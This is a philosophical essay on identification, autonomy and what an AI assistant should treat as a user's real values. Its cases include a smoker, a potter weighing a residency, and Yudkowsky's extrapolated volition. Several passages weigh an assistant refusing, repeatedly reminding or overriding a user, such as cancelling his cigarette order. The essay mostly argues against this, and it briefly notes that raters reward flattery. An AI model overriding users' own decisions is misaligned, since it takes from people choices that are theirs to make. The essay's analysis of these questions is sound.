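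Identification doesn't explain why the doctors should treat Bob and Carl differently. Even if Bob is ashamed of his fear of surgeons and wishes it didn't move him, while Carl is wholehearted, only Bob's doctor has to respect the refusal.

### Patients who are of two minds

A defender of identification might reply that competence, which Bob has, partly consists in identifying with one's decisions. Arpaly tests this connection against medical practice, using four abilities listed in a guide for psychiatrists. A competent patient can understand the relevant facts, appreciate how they apply to her, reason with them to reach a choice, and communicate that choice. Appelbaum and Grisso (1988), in *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment*, had found the same four abilities in the legal standards for competence. They add that doctors should give patients a chance to show their highest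 level of mental functioning, and that only a court can formally declare someone incompetent.

As Arpaly points out, the list contains nothing about hierarchies of desires, alienation or wholeheartedness. The people who typically fail the test are psychotic, severely manic or depressed, very young or extremely forgetful, and theories of identification pay them little attention. Unwilling addicts, people with compulsions and people torn by conflict often have all four abilities, and when they do, they are entitled to refuse treatment. A smoker who hates his habit can therefore turn down treatment for it, even if his craving makes the treatment unattractive.

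Doctors are supposed to increase a patient's autonomy by telling her more about her condition, but these theories don't require an autonomous agent to be well informed. Arpaly notes that Columbus could make a very ill-informed decision to sail west and still meet the conditions for autonomy set by Frankfurt, Velleman or Ekstrom.

The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which governs such decisions in England and Wales, supports her. An adult lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. The Act presumes that adults have capacity, and it forbids treating someone as unable to decide merely because her decision is unwise. Under its code of practice, a decision that is obviously out of character may be a reason to investigate further. So a conflict with someone's settled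 values can raise doubt about her capacity but doesn't establish that she lacks it.

Some writers on medical ethics give values a larger role. *Clinical and Ethical Implications of Impaired Executive Control Functions for Patient Autonomy* counts the ability to weigh benefits and risks by one's own values and goals as part of understanding a treatment. But a patient can have this ability and still choose against her values. In *Autonomy and Orthonomy*, O'Shea cites Scott Kim, who finds a stronger condition in the work of an American presidential commission. Under this condition, a competent choice must reflect the patient's enduring values or at least be consistent with them. Taken strictly, this would mean that a lifelong believer could not competently lose her faith in hospital. It would also require doctors to know which of a patient's values are really hers, and Ahlin (2018) reports that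 no theory of authenticity in bioethics takes complete precedence over the others.

When someone lacks capacity, the Mental Capacity Act requires whoever decides for her to consider her past and present wishes, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced her own decision. So other people then act on what she stands for.

### What the assistant may do about the cigarettes

An assistant that notices the conflict between the smoker's order and his wish to quit can respond in several ways, some much easier to justify than others.

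| Response | What would justify it |
|---|---|
| Comply by ordering the carton | The purchase is his to decide, he understands it, and it doesn't harm others enough to rule it out |
| Ask whether he is sure | There is real doubt about what he wants, and a mistake would cost more than the question |
| Remind him that he is trying to quit | There is good evidence that he is, and no sign that he objects to reminders |
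| Refuse openly, leaving him free to buy cigarettes elsewhere | The assistant has a reason not to take part, such as a law, harm to others or an earlier agreement with him |
| Override him, for example by cancelling an order he has placed himself | He is unable to decide, he agreed to this in advance, or the harm is grave enough to outweigh his right to decide |

Identification best justifies asking and reminding. If the man had never minded smoking, the assistant would have no reason to do either. Both leave the decision with him, and Groll similarly thinks Bob's doctor may try to change Bob's mind. But an assistant that reminds the man four more times after he confirms the order is trying to wear him down.

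An assistant that refuses to buy a smoker cigarettes needs a different kind of reason than his wish to quit. Groll describes Eleanor, who owns a large company and bans trans fats from its cafeteria for her employees' own good, though they unanimously oppose it. He expects many readers to find this unjustified. If she had banned them to save on health-care costs, many people would think she was within her rights. Similarly, an assistant's makers might decide that it will never buy tobacco for anyone, because of the law or because they want no part in the trade. That policy doesn't depend on what the smoker really values. An assistant that buys cigarettes for other people but refuses him because he wants to quit is more like Eleanor when she bans trans fats for her employees' own good.

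The difference between refusing and overriding also depends on how much the assistant controls. A man who can walk to a shop loses little if his assistant won't place the order. But if the assistant manages all his money and he can't buy anything without its help, refusing him amounts to overriding him. The more of his life an assistant runs, the stronger its reasons for refusing need to be.

### Coercion in the name of a real self

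An assistant that cancels the man's order might claim that it hasn't overridden him, because it did what he really wanted. Isaiah Berlin attacked this kind of claim in his 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty". According to O'Shea's summary, Berlin feared that rulers could appeal to a hidden rational self, said to be more real than the self we can observe, to justify terror and totalitarianism in the name of freedom.

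Berlin thought that forcing people to do something for their own good may sometimes be justified. He objected to a ruler who says that he isn't forcing them because their real selves have already agreed. A ruler who admits to coercion has to justify it, and his subjects can dispute the justification. But if he claims that their real selves have agreed, he can dismiss their protests as a sign that they don't know themselves.

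This objection isn't entirely fair to theories of identification. Frankfurt and Watson build the self out of desires and judgments that a person actually has, so nobody is free to invent a self for him. The smoker does wish to quit, and he would say so. But the bad argument adds only a small claim to this, that stopping a man from acting on a craving he disowns doesn't interfere with him. That is false, because he gave the order and it was his to give, so the assistant needs an excuse for stopping him, though it may have a good one.

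The argument is more dangerous when people are wrong about themselves. A man may think he rejects his ambition when his whole life is organised around it, and his sister may see this more clearly than he does. If his refusals bound other people only when they expressed what he identifies with, she could not only correct his opinion of himself but also accept a promotion for him over his protests. In fact, he can turn down the job even if he is wrong about his own character.

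### Lynn and her attraction to women

Berlin's rulers claim to know what is most real about a person, but "most real" can mean two things. In an example of Arpaly's, a woman called Lynn discovers that she is a lesbian, wishes she hadn't, and doesn't want her attraction to women to move her. If she asked her favourite professor for help, he or she would probably tell her to accept who she is and stop suppressing her true self. If she read the philosophical literature on identification, she would probably conclude that the attraction is not truly hers. Arpaly thinks this counts strongly against the literature.

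Lippert-Rasmussen (2003), in *Identification and responsibility*, argues that writers on the subject often conflate two conceptions of the real self. On an *authority* conception, a person's real self consists of the attitudes that have a special standing to speak for her. On an *authenticity* conception, it consists of her deepest and most genuine commitments and desires, and repressed longings are strong candidates. He holds that only the authority conception is relevant to moral responsibility.

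In *Demystifying the Deep Self View*, Gorman uses this distinction to answer Arpaly. A theory of the deep self should imply only that if Lynn slept with a woman without valuing, endorsing, planning or caring about it in any sense, her act would lack the authorisation that responsibility requires. The theory need not specify who Lynn authentically is or imply that she should resist the attraction. Someone who accepts the theory can also tell her to embrace the attraction.

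The reply works for a theory of responsibility, but it limits what such a theory can do for an assistant. Suppose Lynn has an assistant that manages her messages, and a woman she has met invites her to dinner. The assistant might decline for her if it acted on the attitudes that speak for her, or accept and book a table if it acted on her authentic desires. Doing either without asking her would be outrageous. If it asks and she says yes, it can accept without knowing whether she now endorses her attraction or is giving in to it for one evening.

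If a designer chose authenticity as the better guide because most people today would side with the professor, somebody would still have to decide which of Lynn's desires are deepest, and people's judgments about that tend to follow their own moral views. The professor also only gives advice, and Lynn may follow it, ignore it or find another professor.

### Respect for what a person stands for

Respecting someone may involve more than following their orders. A good friend pays attention to what we stand for as well as what we say in the moment. Grill defends a version of this view in *Respect for what?*. He thinks that we are partly our acting selves and partly our reflective minds, so other people have some reason to go along with our choices and some reason to satisfy our preferences. By a preference he means an overall judgment that one thing is better than another, whether it comes from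 careful thought or a spontaneous reaction. He thinks informed and coherent preferences deserve extra respect.

Suppose a vegetarian picks up a beef wrap in a cafeteria by mistake. Her colleague has good reason to intervene, out of respect for her preferences as well as concern for her well-being. Grill adds that simply swapping the wrap on her tray for a hummus one would still be slightly disrespectful, because she did choose the beef one. The smoker's case looks similar. He has chosen to order cigarettes, but on the whole he prefers to quit, so respect for him gives the assistant a reason to place the order and a reason not to.

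Grill weighs conflicting preferences by their intensity, which he measures by what a person would sacrifice to satisfy them. If someone would pay $5 to eat her cake and $7 to keep it, respecting her means helping her to keep it. This seems reasonable for cake but is harder to accept for Bob, who probably has hundreds of preferences that he can satisfy only if he survives, some of which may be very intense. Grill says that when a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge, his preferences taken together will almost certainly favour stopping him, even if he has heard a warning and decided to cross anyway. By the same reasoning, Bob's doctor might operate on him out of respect. Grill can answer that Bob's choice also has weight, but the doctor would still be the one weighing it, which is what Bob objected to.

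The view is more convincing when the person has made no decision to follow. Knutzen (2020), in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, describes an unconscious Jehovah's Witness who will die without a blood transfusion. Her doctor knows she would not want one. Knutzen isn't sure what the doctor should ultimately do, but thinks respect gives the doctor powerful reasons to withhold the blood. Those reasons would be weaker if she had only been exploring the religion for a couple of weeks, or if somebody had brainwashed her. Her wish is the same in each version, so the difference must lie in how the wish relates to her authentic self.

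Identification clearly matters in this example. Now suppose the woman who has been casually interested in the religion for two weeks is awake, has all four abilities, is under no pressure, and refuses the blood. Doctors in England would have to respect her refusal, however shallow they thought her faith was. She has now made a decision, though her commitment is no deeper than it was when she was unconscious.

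An assistant will often be in the first doctor's position, because nobody gives instructions about everything. If an invitation arrives while the man who quarrelled with his friend is on a long flight, the assistant has to guess what to do. The man values the friendship, which is a good reason not to decline, and he can correct the guess when he lands.

### Commitments that bind a later self

The smoker could also have dealt with the conflict in advance by telling the assistant in January never to order cigarettes for him, even if he begged. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to tie him tighter if he asks them to let him go. The crew are right to ignore his later orders, which may seem to show that they are obeying the real Ulysses.

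But Ulysses's crew and the smoker's assistant are also obeying an instruction. If Ulysses had disapproved of dying on the rocks but said nothing, his disapproval would not have authorised anyone to tie him up. Likewise, if the smoker had never mentioned his wish to quit, his assistant would have no agreement to enforce. So advance commitments show that an earlier instruction can sometimes prevail over a later one, which is different from a value prevailing over an instruction.

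Deciding when the earlier instruction should prevail is hard. Under the Mental Capacity Act, an adult can refuse a medical treatment in advance, and a valid refusal binds her doctors once she has lost capacity. While she has capacity, her present decision prevails. Groll similarly thinks that if Carl had refused the feeding tube while competent, his refusal would bind others in much the same way as Bob's. Under this rule, Ulysses's earlier instruction prevails if the song takes away his ability to weigh the danger. The smoker's probably doesn't, because he knows what cigarettes do and remembers what he said in January.

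Philosophers disagree about what should guide doctors even when a patient has lost much of her capacity. As Groll recounts, Ronald Dworkin distinguished critical interests, which only a competent person can have, from experiential interests, and gave priority to the critical ones. On this view, a woman's earlier refusal of treatment could bind her doctors although she now has dementia and seems content. Rebecca Dresser would sometimes set the refusal aside if the woman's present life offers reasonable pleasure and satisfaction. Agnieszka Jaworska argues that many people with Alzheimer's disease remain competent about matters that affect their basic well-being, so their present wishes still have authority.

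Outside medicine, people can sometimes bind themselves while they remain competent. In Britain, a gambler can bar himself from licensed gambling websites for at least six months, and he can't end the ban early. This seems acceptable partly because he chose the terms himself and because the websites only withhold their own services, without stopping him from gambling elsewhere. An assistant could offer the smoker a similar arrangement, in which it delays any order for cigarettes until the next morning. If he accepted it knowing that he couldn't cancel it at night, the assistant may refuse his order on Friday, but it has no permission to cancel an order that he places with the shop himself.

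### The ability to respond to reasons

If identification doesn't give Bob the right to refuse, Knutzen thinks the ability to recognise and respond to reasons does. Adults have a much stronger claim than children to make their own mistakes, and Knutzen attributes this to adults' responsibility for their choices. The claim also depends on what a person knows. It is harder to justify stopping a man who knows that a bridge is unsafe than one who doesn't.

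Knutzen then argues that theories of identification describe the wrong kind of responsibility. They can explain why a choice reflects on someone, which is attributability. But a person might wholeheartedly endorse her choices while being blind to everything that makes them good or bad. Knutzen compares such people to blindfolded dart throwers. It would be strange to criticise their aim or to insist that they live with the results because the throws were authentically theirs.

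Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, whom O'Shea discusses, agree with Watson that a desire gains no special authority by being about another desire. They recommend replacing autonomy (self-rule) with *orthonomy* (right rule), which requires a person's values to be responsive to reasons. O'Shea prefers to treat this responsiveness as part of autonomy.

These views could raise Berlin's worry again. If people govern themselves only when they respond correctly to reasons, someone who makes a foolish choice isn't governing herself, and stopping her wouldn't violate her autonomy. Knutzen avoids this result by basing the right on the ability to respond to reasons, whether or not a person uses it well. People with that ability have a right to smoke, climb dangerous mountains and make other bad choices about their own lives, perhaps up to some limit.

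Knutzen also suggests that the right depends on reaching a threshold of ability, which need not be very high. People above it would have the same right even if some of them reason much better than others. If an AI reasons better than its user, the user's right would still depend on his own abilities, not on whether he is the best judge available. Knutzen thinks others may have strong reasons to let us have our way even when they know better.

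John Christman objects that such theories invite a sliding scale on which less competent people get less protection. Knutzen's reply draws on Ian Carter's idea of *opacity respect*, which means declining to look closely at differences in competence among people above the threshold. Knutzen also accepts that simple tests like those in medicine may be the best workable standard, even if they pass some people who aren't really competent. An assistant that reads all of a man's messages could estimate how well he is reasoning at any hour, but opacity respect would be a reason not to give his orders less weight when he is tired.

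A craving may still sometimes be so strong that the smoker can't respond to any reason against it. Knutzen allows that the relevant ability may include being able to use one's competence on a particular occasion, so the smoker might fall below the threshold at such times. The assistant would then have a better case for overriding him, and his long-standing wish to quit would help it decide what to do instead. But the case would rest on his inability to respond to reasons, so it would apply just as well to Frankfurt's willing addict, who identifies with his craving completely, if the craving left him equally unresponsive to reasons.

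## From a set of attitudes to a ranking of outcomes

Suppose we know which attitudes are a person's own, that satisfying them would benefit her, and that she has authorised an assistant to act on them. This may still not determine what the assistant should do. Consider a potter who loves her craft and her family. Both loves pass every test of identification. She wants them to move her, thinks them worthwhile, plans her life around them and would be sorry to lose either. A famous workshop has offered her a two-year residency abroad. She asks her assistant whether it would be better, by her own values, to accept it or to stay at home and make tableware part-time.

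### Acts already done and outcomes not yet chosen

A theory of responsibility classifies something a person has done as her own act or not, based on her psychology when she did it. Going abroad would express the potter's love of her craft, and staying would express her love of her family. Either act would be her own, and other people could admire or resent her for it. This is sensible for a theory of responsibility, because people are responsible for hard choices whichever way they go. But an adviser who told her in advance that either choice would be truly hers wouldn't help her much to decide.

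A value target has to compare outcomes before anyone has chosen one. A list of the potter's values is enough for this when one outcome is at least as good by every value on the list and better by at least one. But each of her options is better by one value and worse by another. Suppose the assistant scores each option from 0 to 10 on each value. The residency, option A, gets 9 for craft and 2 for family. Staying at home, option B, gets 3 and 7. If both values have a weight of 0.5, A wins by 5.5 to 5.0. If craft has a weight of 0.4 and family 0.6, B wins by 5.4 to 4.8. If craft has weight w and family has weight 1 − w, A scores 2 + 7w and B scores 7 − 4w, so A wins whenever w is above 5/11, or about 0.45. Both values belong to the potter's deep self, but that doesn't determine whether w is 0.5 or 0.4.

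A weight of 0.5 also means nothing until we know how big a unit of each value is. If the assistant had scored family from 0 to 20, the same facts would have given A 9 and 4, and B 3 and 14, and equal weights would have favoured B by 8.5 to 6.5. Adding may also be the wrong way to combine the scores. Someone who thinks a life goes only as well as its most neglected part would compare the lower of each option's original scores, 2 for A and 3 for B, and choose B.

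Watson's theory comes close to supplying a ranking, because the decision-theoretic model he borrows assigns a value to each possible state of affairs. But the model describes an agent who has already weighed their values against each other. If the potter hasn't done this, Watson's test counts both values as hers but doesn't determine how much weight each gets.

Perhaps the strengths of a person's desires could supply her preferences between outcomes. Fanciullo's *On Sense and Preference* cites an argument by John Pollock that people must work out most of their preferences from the strengths of their desires. A future that varies in only 300 yes-or-no respects could turn out in 2^300 ways, which is about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Nobody could store a separate preference for each pair of such futures, since there would be more preferences than particles in the universe. Pollock thought that roughly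 600 facts about a person's desires could generate the same information.

However, theories of identification exist largely because the strength of a desire is a poor guide to where a person stands. The unwilling addict's craving may be the strongest desire he has. A defender could use identification to exclude the craving and then weigh the remaining desires by strength. This is reasonable, but it adds a second theory that needs its own defence, since the potter may feel a much stronger pull towards her wheel than towards her son's homework without thinking that pots matter more.

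There may also be no preference to find. In Fanciullo's example, you want a cold glass of water now and to catch a flight later. You may have no preference between them because you have never had to compare them. You acquire one when someone tells you that fetching the water will make you miss the flight. The potter may likewise have had no preference between craft and family until the workshop's letter arrived.

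### Policies about weight

The best reply is that the deep self can contain the weights too. On Bratman's theory, a person's own attitudes include policies about how much weight to give different considerations when she deliberates. Suppose the potter decided when her first child was born that her family would count for more than her work, and she has kept to this ever since. This policy is as much her own as the two values are, and an assistant that ignored it would misunderstand her.

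Her policy implies that w is below 0.5, but that doesn't settle the choice, because A still wins when w lies between 5/11 and 0.5. At 0.48, for example, the residency wins by 5.36 to 5.08 even though family has the greater weight. Few people have policies precise enough to exclude cases like this. But if she has resolved never to spend more than a month away from her children while they are at school, the assistant can rule out the residency without scoring anything. For everyday work such as answering invitations and booking travel, a few such rules may be enough.

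Policies are less useful in situations people didn't have in mind when they adopted them. Imagine a treatment that lets the potter do without sleep. Her policy grew out of choices about weekends and school holidays, so the assistant can't work out from it whether her extra eight hours a night should be spent at the kiln. She could extend the policy in several ways that fit everything she has decided so far. This is a problem for a designer who wants an AI to rank such outcomes before the potter has considered them. It isn't an objection to Bratman, because he was explaining how people govern themselves, and the potter can settle the matter when it comes up.

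The designer may not need a complete ranking. Arbital discusses someone who would choose onions over pineapple on a pizza, pineapple over mushrooms, and mushrooms over onions. No assignment of values to the three toppings fits all these choices. We could still help this person by offering the topping they would pick from all three at once, offering the one they would enjoy most, or letting them choose and making sure the pizza isn't poisonous.

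The pizza example is a good reason not to exaggerate the difficulty about weights, at least for an assistant that can hand the decision back. It is less reassuring for a superintelligent machine whose choices shape everyone's future, because people couldn't review all of those choices. Yudkowsky wants such a machine to stop guessing when what people would want becomes too unpredictable, which he calls *spread*, or too self-contradictory, which he calls *muddle*. A young AI would then leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down.

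### Outcomes in which the person changes

When we ask whether an act reflects on someone, we hold her psychology fixed as it was when she acted. An AI that ranks outcomes can't do this so easily, because some outcomes include changes in her psychology. Two years among ambitious potters would probably make the potter care more about her craft, while two years at home might make her care less about it. Suppose she now gives the two values equal weight, and that her weights would change as follows.

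| Whose weights | Weight of craft | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The potter now | 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| The potter after two years abroad | 0.7 | 6.9 | 4.2 |
| The potter after two years at home | 0.3 | 4.1 | 5.8 |

Whichever option she takes, she will think afterwards that she chose well. The assistant could judge each option by the weights she would have after taking it, which gives a score of 6.9 for A and 5.8 for B. But the assistant could then get a higher score by making her stop caring about her family altogether, since the weight of craft would rise to 1 and A would score 9.

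Judging everything by her present weights removes this incentive, but it also commits her to her present priorities, including any she would have good reason to outgrow. A 20-year-old who can't imagine wanting children may be glad at 40 that nobody arranged her life on the assumption that she never would.

### Two readings of "the people we wished we were"

Yudkowsky's formula does allow for change, since it refers to what we would wish if we were more the people we wished we were. On one reading of this clause, the AI might take a person's existing self and remove the motives she rejects. On another, it might work out what she would want if she became someone she aspires to be.

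The story of Fred and Steve gives us no reason to prefer one reading, since Steve survives on both. Fred rejects hatred as a reason to kill, so purifying him removes the hatred. He also hopes to grow into what Yudkowsky calls a celestial being of pure energy, who won't hate anyone.

They can give different rankings in the potter's case. Suppose she is ashamed of envying a more successful rival, and also wishes she were a patient person who enjoyed long evenings with small children, though she now finds them rather dull. If we remove the envy, she may still give craft and family equal weight, and the residency ranks above staying at home. If we imagine her as that patient person, her weights might be 0.4 for craft and 0.6 for family, and staying at home ranks higher.

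Theories of identification support the purifying reading fairly directly. The potter wants to be rid of her envy, so Frankfurt's test excludes it. The theories give less support to the aspirational reading. Her *wish* to be patient is her own by most of the tests, but the patience isn't, because she doesn't have it. The patient woman's preference for evenings at home is even further from anything in the potter's mind.

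Yudkowsky seems to want both. He asks whether Fred wants a given desire included in his volition, which suggests purification. But he also distinguishes "human" (what we are) from "humane" (what we wish we were), and he wants the extrapolation to include our aspiration to be humane. He admits that including it can increase the spread, because uncertainty about what kind of person to be may affect millions of other decisions. Including it can also reduce the spread. Someone who can't decide between living in Detroit and in Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if she were nicer. Her volition would then be easier to predict, but it is hard to see how sending her to Australia would help her as she is now, choosing between Detroit and Salt Lake City.

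The philosopher Connie Rosati objects that some theories of a person's good identify her with her current system of motives and so can't properly address what kind of person she should be. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu responds by suggesting that we count her personal ideals as part of that system. This seems right as psychology, since the potter's wish to be patient does influence what she does. But it makes the ideal one motive among several, and we then need to know how much it weighs against her boredom.

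A recent proposal uses people's aspirations without relying on either reading of the clause. Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that designers should not align AI with aggregated human preferences. People who rate a system's answers often reward flattery, although on reflection they want accuracy and honesty from it. Kazeev and Phan would make competence the system's objective and treat accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as limits that it may not violate to get better results. These aspirations are about the assistant, so a vain man can want an honest assistant without wishing to be less vain himself. The limits would not rank the potter's options, because both are honest and lawful. Kazeev and Phan leave such trade-offs to the user's own goals.

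### Higher-order attitudes in theories of value

Lewis and Railton had already used higher-order attitudes to explain value. In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, Lewis (1999) defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. For him, valuing something is desiring to desire it. An unwilling addict desires the drug but desires not to desire it, so he doesn't value it. If he wants to desire a life without the drug, he values that life even if he doesn't desire it.

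The structure resembles Frankfurt's, but the details differ because Lewis is explaining what it is to value something. Frankfurt's test concerns which desire a person wants to move him to act, whereas Lewis's concerns which desires he wants to have. On a simple reading of Lewis's formula, the doctor who wants to feel his patients' craving for a drug would therefore count as valuing the drug. We can avoid this by requiring that a person want the desire for its own sake, since the doctor wants the craving only as a way of understanding his patients. Frankfurt's test doesn't need this requirement, because the doctor doesn't want the craving to move him.

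Lewis's theory also needs a reason why desiring to desire something should bear on its value. Sobel (2009) reports in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that Michael Smith has argued that theories which base reasons on desires can't justify favouring second-order desires over whichever desires are stronger. Watson had raised a similar objection to Frankfurt, but an answer that works for responsibility may not work for value. A second-order desire might show what someone stands for, and so help explain blame, even if what he stands for is worthless.

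Lewis can reply that the ideal conditions would correct many foolish ideals. In Sobel's account, they require completely accurate powers of imagination, so a person has to picture vividly what he wants to want. But JoJo might picture his victims' suffering perfectly and still want to enjoy it. Lewis's definition concerns what *we* would value, so one dictator's son doesn't determine what is valuable. Lewis concedes, though, that his theory comes uncomfortably close to implying that different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different.

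Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) is more directly useful for a value target because its subject is what is good for a particular person. Railton imagines giving a person, A, full information about himself and his situation, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and flawless reasoning about means and ends. We then ask this idealized person, A-Plus, what he would want A to want if A-Plus were about to be in A's position.

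Railton's example is Lonnie, a homesick traveller with an upset stomach who craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make this worse. Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who does know this, would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, even though Lonnie finds them distasteful. Railton concludes that clear fluids are good for Lonnie. This is true because of the facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances that Lonnie-Plus is responding to.

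Lonnie may well identify with his craving for milk. It reminds him of home, he is happy for it to move him, and he has no policy against it. Railton's theory still rules it out and selects a drink Lonnie has no desire for, because the higher-order attitude that matters belongs to Lonnie-Plus, who is better informed than Lonnie. So the two theories can select quite different things, even though both refer to wanting someone to have certain wants.

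Railton also offers a kind of evidence that theories of identification don't usually need. Tad, another dehydrated traveller, wants clear fluids, drinks them and perks up, while Lonnie remains listless. Railton thinks the best explanation is that Tad's wants fit his interests better than Lonnie's fit his. We can't test a theory of blame by checking whether people feel better. We can therefore reuse the structure of a higher-order theory to explain a person's good, but it needs support from cases like Tad's rather than from cases of hypnosis or compulsion.

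Railton thinks A-Plus's views generate a ranking of what would be better or worse for A, which a bare list of attitudes lacked. The potter's informed self would know how the residency would turn out, how often her son would cry on the phone, and how good her glazes would become. She could then say which life she would want the actual potter to seek.

Knowing all this may still not determine her weights. Railton gives two tentative reasons for thinking that an informed person's desires are definite enough for his theory. A huge change in someone's beliefs can consist of many small ones, and we often know how a small one would affect desire. People with similar beliefs also tend to have similar desires, so a complete set of beliefs might settle a person's desires fairly completely. He calls the assumptions behind both arguments big ifs. The first assumption fails if the order of learning matters.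 A potter who learned about her future glazes before her son's loneliness might end up with different priorities from one who learned about the loneliness first.

Railton accepts that several lives may be equally good for someone, and that some people may have interests in things we find repulsive. He would rather call those things morally bad than deny that they are good for the person. An AI that used his theory as its value target would therefore need a limit on harm to others.

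### Objections to idealised advisers

Rosati (1995) objects to theories on which a person's good depends on what she would want for herself if she fully understood, intellectually and imaginatively, every life open to her. According to Norlin's (1995) review, Rosati argues that a person's good must connect with what she cares about, and that her fully informed self may care about other things. For example, a tactless woman's informed self has to empathise with her friends to grasp how much she hurts them. If the woman herself has no empathy, she may not care what this more sensitive self wants for her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants her to.

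This objection seems less serious when the adviser's extra knowledge is about something the person already cares about. Lonnie wants to feel better, so he has good reason to listen. The objection is more serious when the person would need a different character to understand an option.

Rosati also doubts that such an adviser could exist. Choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream barely changes your tastes, but someone choosing whether to spend her life noticing other people's feelings or stubbornly ignoring them is also choosing which sensibilities to develop. An adviser who fully appreciated both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no stable personality left with which to prefer one. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such a person is hard to imagine. He also points out that her arguments target *full* information. A theory could instead ask what a person would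 want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing, and Rosati might accept that.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the full-information approach unworkable. *Ideal advisor theories and personal CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous crazy88 and a co-author, applies four of his objections to Yudkowsky's proposal:

- People's outlooks change, so each person has many idealised selves, one for each time, and their advice may conflict.
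- Some lives can be judged only from experience, and experience of one life can bias the next. The adviser might live them one at a time and forget each in between, but once the memories returned, her outlook might be too different for her to judge any of the lives fairly.
- The process of forgetting and remembering might drive her insane.
- After such a perfect existence, she might think that her ordinary self would be better off dead, just as we might think about ourselves after severe brain damage.

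In his 2009 paper, Sobel uses first kisses to illustrate the trouble with experience. Nobody could try every possible first kiss, because after one, the rest would no longer be first.

crazy88 and the co-author reply that Railton and Yudkowsky have different aims. Railton is saying what a person's good consists in, so his theory has to give a plausible answer in every case. Yudkowsky wants a procedure that tells a machine what people value, and the procedure only has to be accurate enough. They suggest simulating many versions of a person, developed along different paths, and letting some of them vote and trade in a parliament, an idea they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. No member has to live every life, so nobody needs to forget anything, and voting combines the conflicting advice.

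The parliament is a sensible way to use several imperfect advisers, but the problem of how to weight them returns as the problem of how to allocate seats. If it contains six versions of the potter who went abroad and five who stayed at home, a simple majority favours the residency, and reversing the numbers reverses the result. Trading could soften this, since members who care little about an issue could give way to those who care more, but the number of seats would still affect their bargaining power. crazy88 and the co-author acknowledge a related danger. If most of a person's possible lives would drive her mad, a parliament chosen at random could have a mad majority.

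Some replies accept that the ranking will have gaps. In gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a reconstruction of Sobel's argument, the premise most open to attack is that the adviser must never err. One commenter there suggests that if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and some another, the two lives may be incomparable. This is plausible for the potter, and someone who had to decide for her might toss a coin. But a theory that implied the options in most important choices were incomparable would be a poor guide for a machine that has to make those choices.

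In a comment on *Ideal advisor theories and personal CEV*, Yudkowsky questions whether we should judge a life as we would if we had lived it. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think it was a wonderful idea, but he doesn't want that to count as a reason to give it to him. He would rather judge future experiences by his current values, which include how much he now cares about satisfying desires he might acquire. He also suggests that an adviser would call an ordinary life worse than death only if she compared it with her own, as people do when they feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain. An adviser who ranked outcomes directly wouldn't make this mistake. Another commenter adds that such an adviser would surely recommend improving the ordinary person's life, not ending it.

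The heroin example is convincing, but it is in tension with the aspirational reading of Yudkowsky's formula. If present values judge future selves, the patient potter matters only as much as the actual potter wants to resemble her. The aspirational clause would then be fairly modest, and it would need to specify how much the actual potter's wish to be like her counts against what she wants today.

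### Agreeing with one's improved self

Several of these theories are meant to keep a person's good connected to what could appeal to her. Noggle relies on central concerns partly because using an ideal observer instead seems to him to cut this connection. Fanciullo similarly warns that satisfying the preferences of a person's perfectly rational self might leave the actual person indifferent, or even deeply upset.

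Sobel replies that a good needn't feel alien just because we don't want it yet. If you would love butter pecan ice cream once you tried it, then it suits you. A visitor would be strange to refuse to ask local people about restaurants because their information might change his desires. Misinformation can affect our deepest concerns too. *On the limits of idealized values* describes Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy. The puppy is really a simple robot without consciousness. Alfred would stop caring about its happiness in this way if he knew, and he would hardly complain that his informed self had betrayed his values.

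Sobel is answering David Enoch, who asked in 2005 why anyone who grounds a person's good in her desires should idealise those desires at all. We check a watch's batteries because there is a correct time for it to show, but if the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Sobel replies that there is something for an informed desire to get right, namely what the option would actually be like. Testers finding out which ice cream someone likes best may cleanse her palate between flavours without any view about which one she ought to prefer.

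This is a good reason to correct the potter's beliefs about the residency, but not to make her more patient, since a more patient woman may enjoy evenings at home more without having a more accurate idea of them. If the potter's improved character has any authority, it must come from her actual wish to have that character, so a defender of the clause needs something like a theory of identification after all. But Noggle gives some of a person's actual desires more importance than others, and Sobel reports that Enoch asked him the same kind of question, namely why those desires should count for more.

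Railton's version leaves more room for the actual person, because A-Plus advises someone in A's position. A patient potter might prefer evenings at home for herself and still advise her restless counterpart to take the residency, since two resentful years at home would make everyone miserable. An AI that gave the actual potter what the patient one would choose for herself would make the mistake Railton's question was designed to avoid. Yudkowsky's clause needs the same care, because the AI would be acting on people who have not yet improved.

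Whether the potter identifies with her improved self's advice therefore depends on what the improvement involved. If she learns that the famous teacher is leaving the workshop, she may change her mind at once and regard the new decision as entirely hers. If she learns that a more patient version of her would stay at home, she may agree, or she may reply that she isn't that person and would be bored. Yudkowsky calls his measure of this *distance*. It is short if you would readily agree with your extrapolated volition once someone explained it, medium if you would need long education and argument, and long if you would find it incomprehensible. He places sparing Steve at a medium distance, though he suspects we would call it short if people routinely modified themselves.

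Yudkowsky wants greater distance to weaken positive recommendations faster than warnings. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our unimaginably distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but is probably a good reason to stop them destroying the cheesecakes they have. The rule works well when an AI can prevent something without choosing what happens instead. It helps less with the residency, because a warning against going abroad is also a recommendation to stay at home.

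## Finding out what a person identifies with

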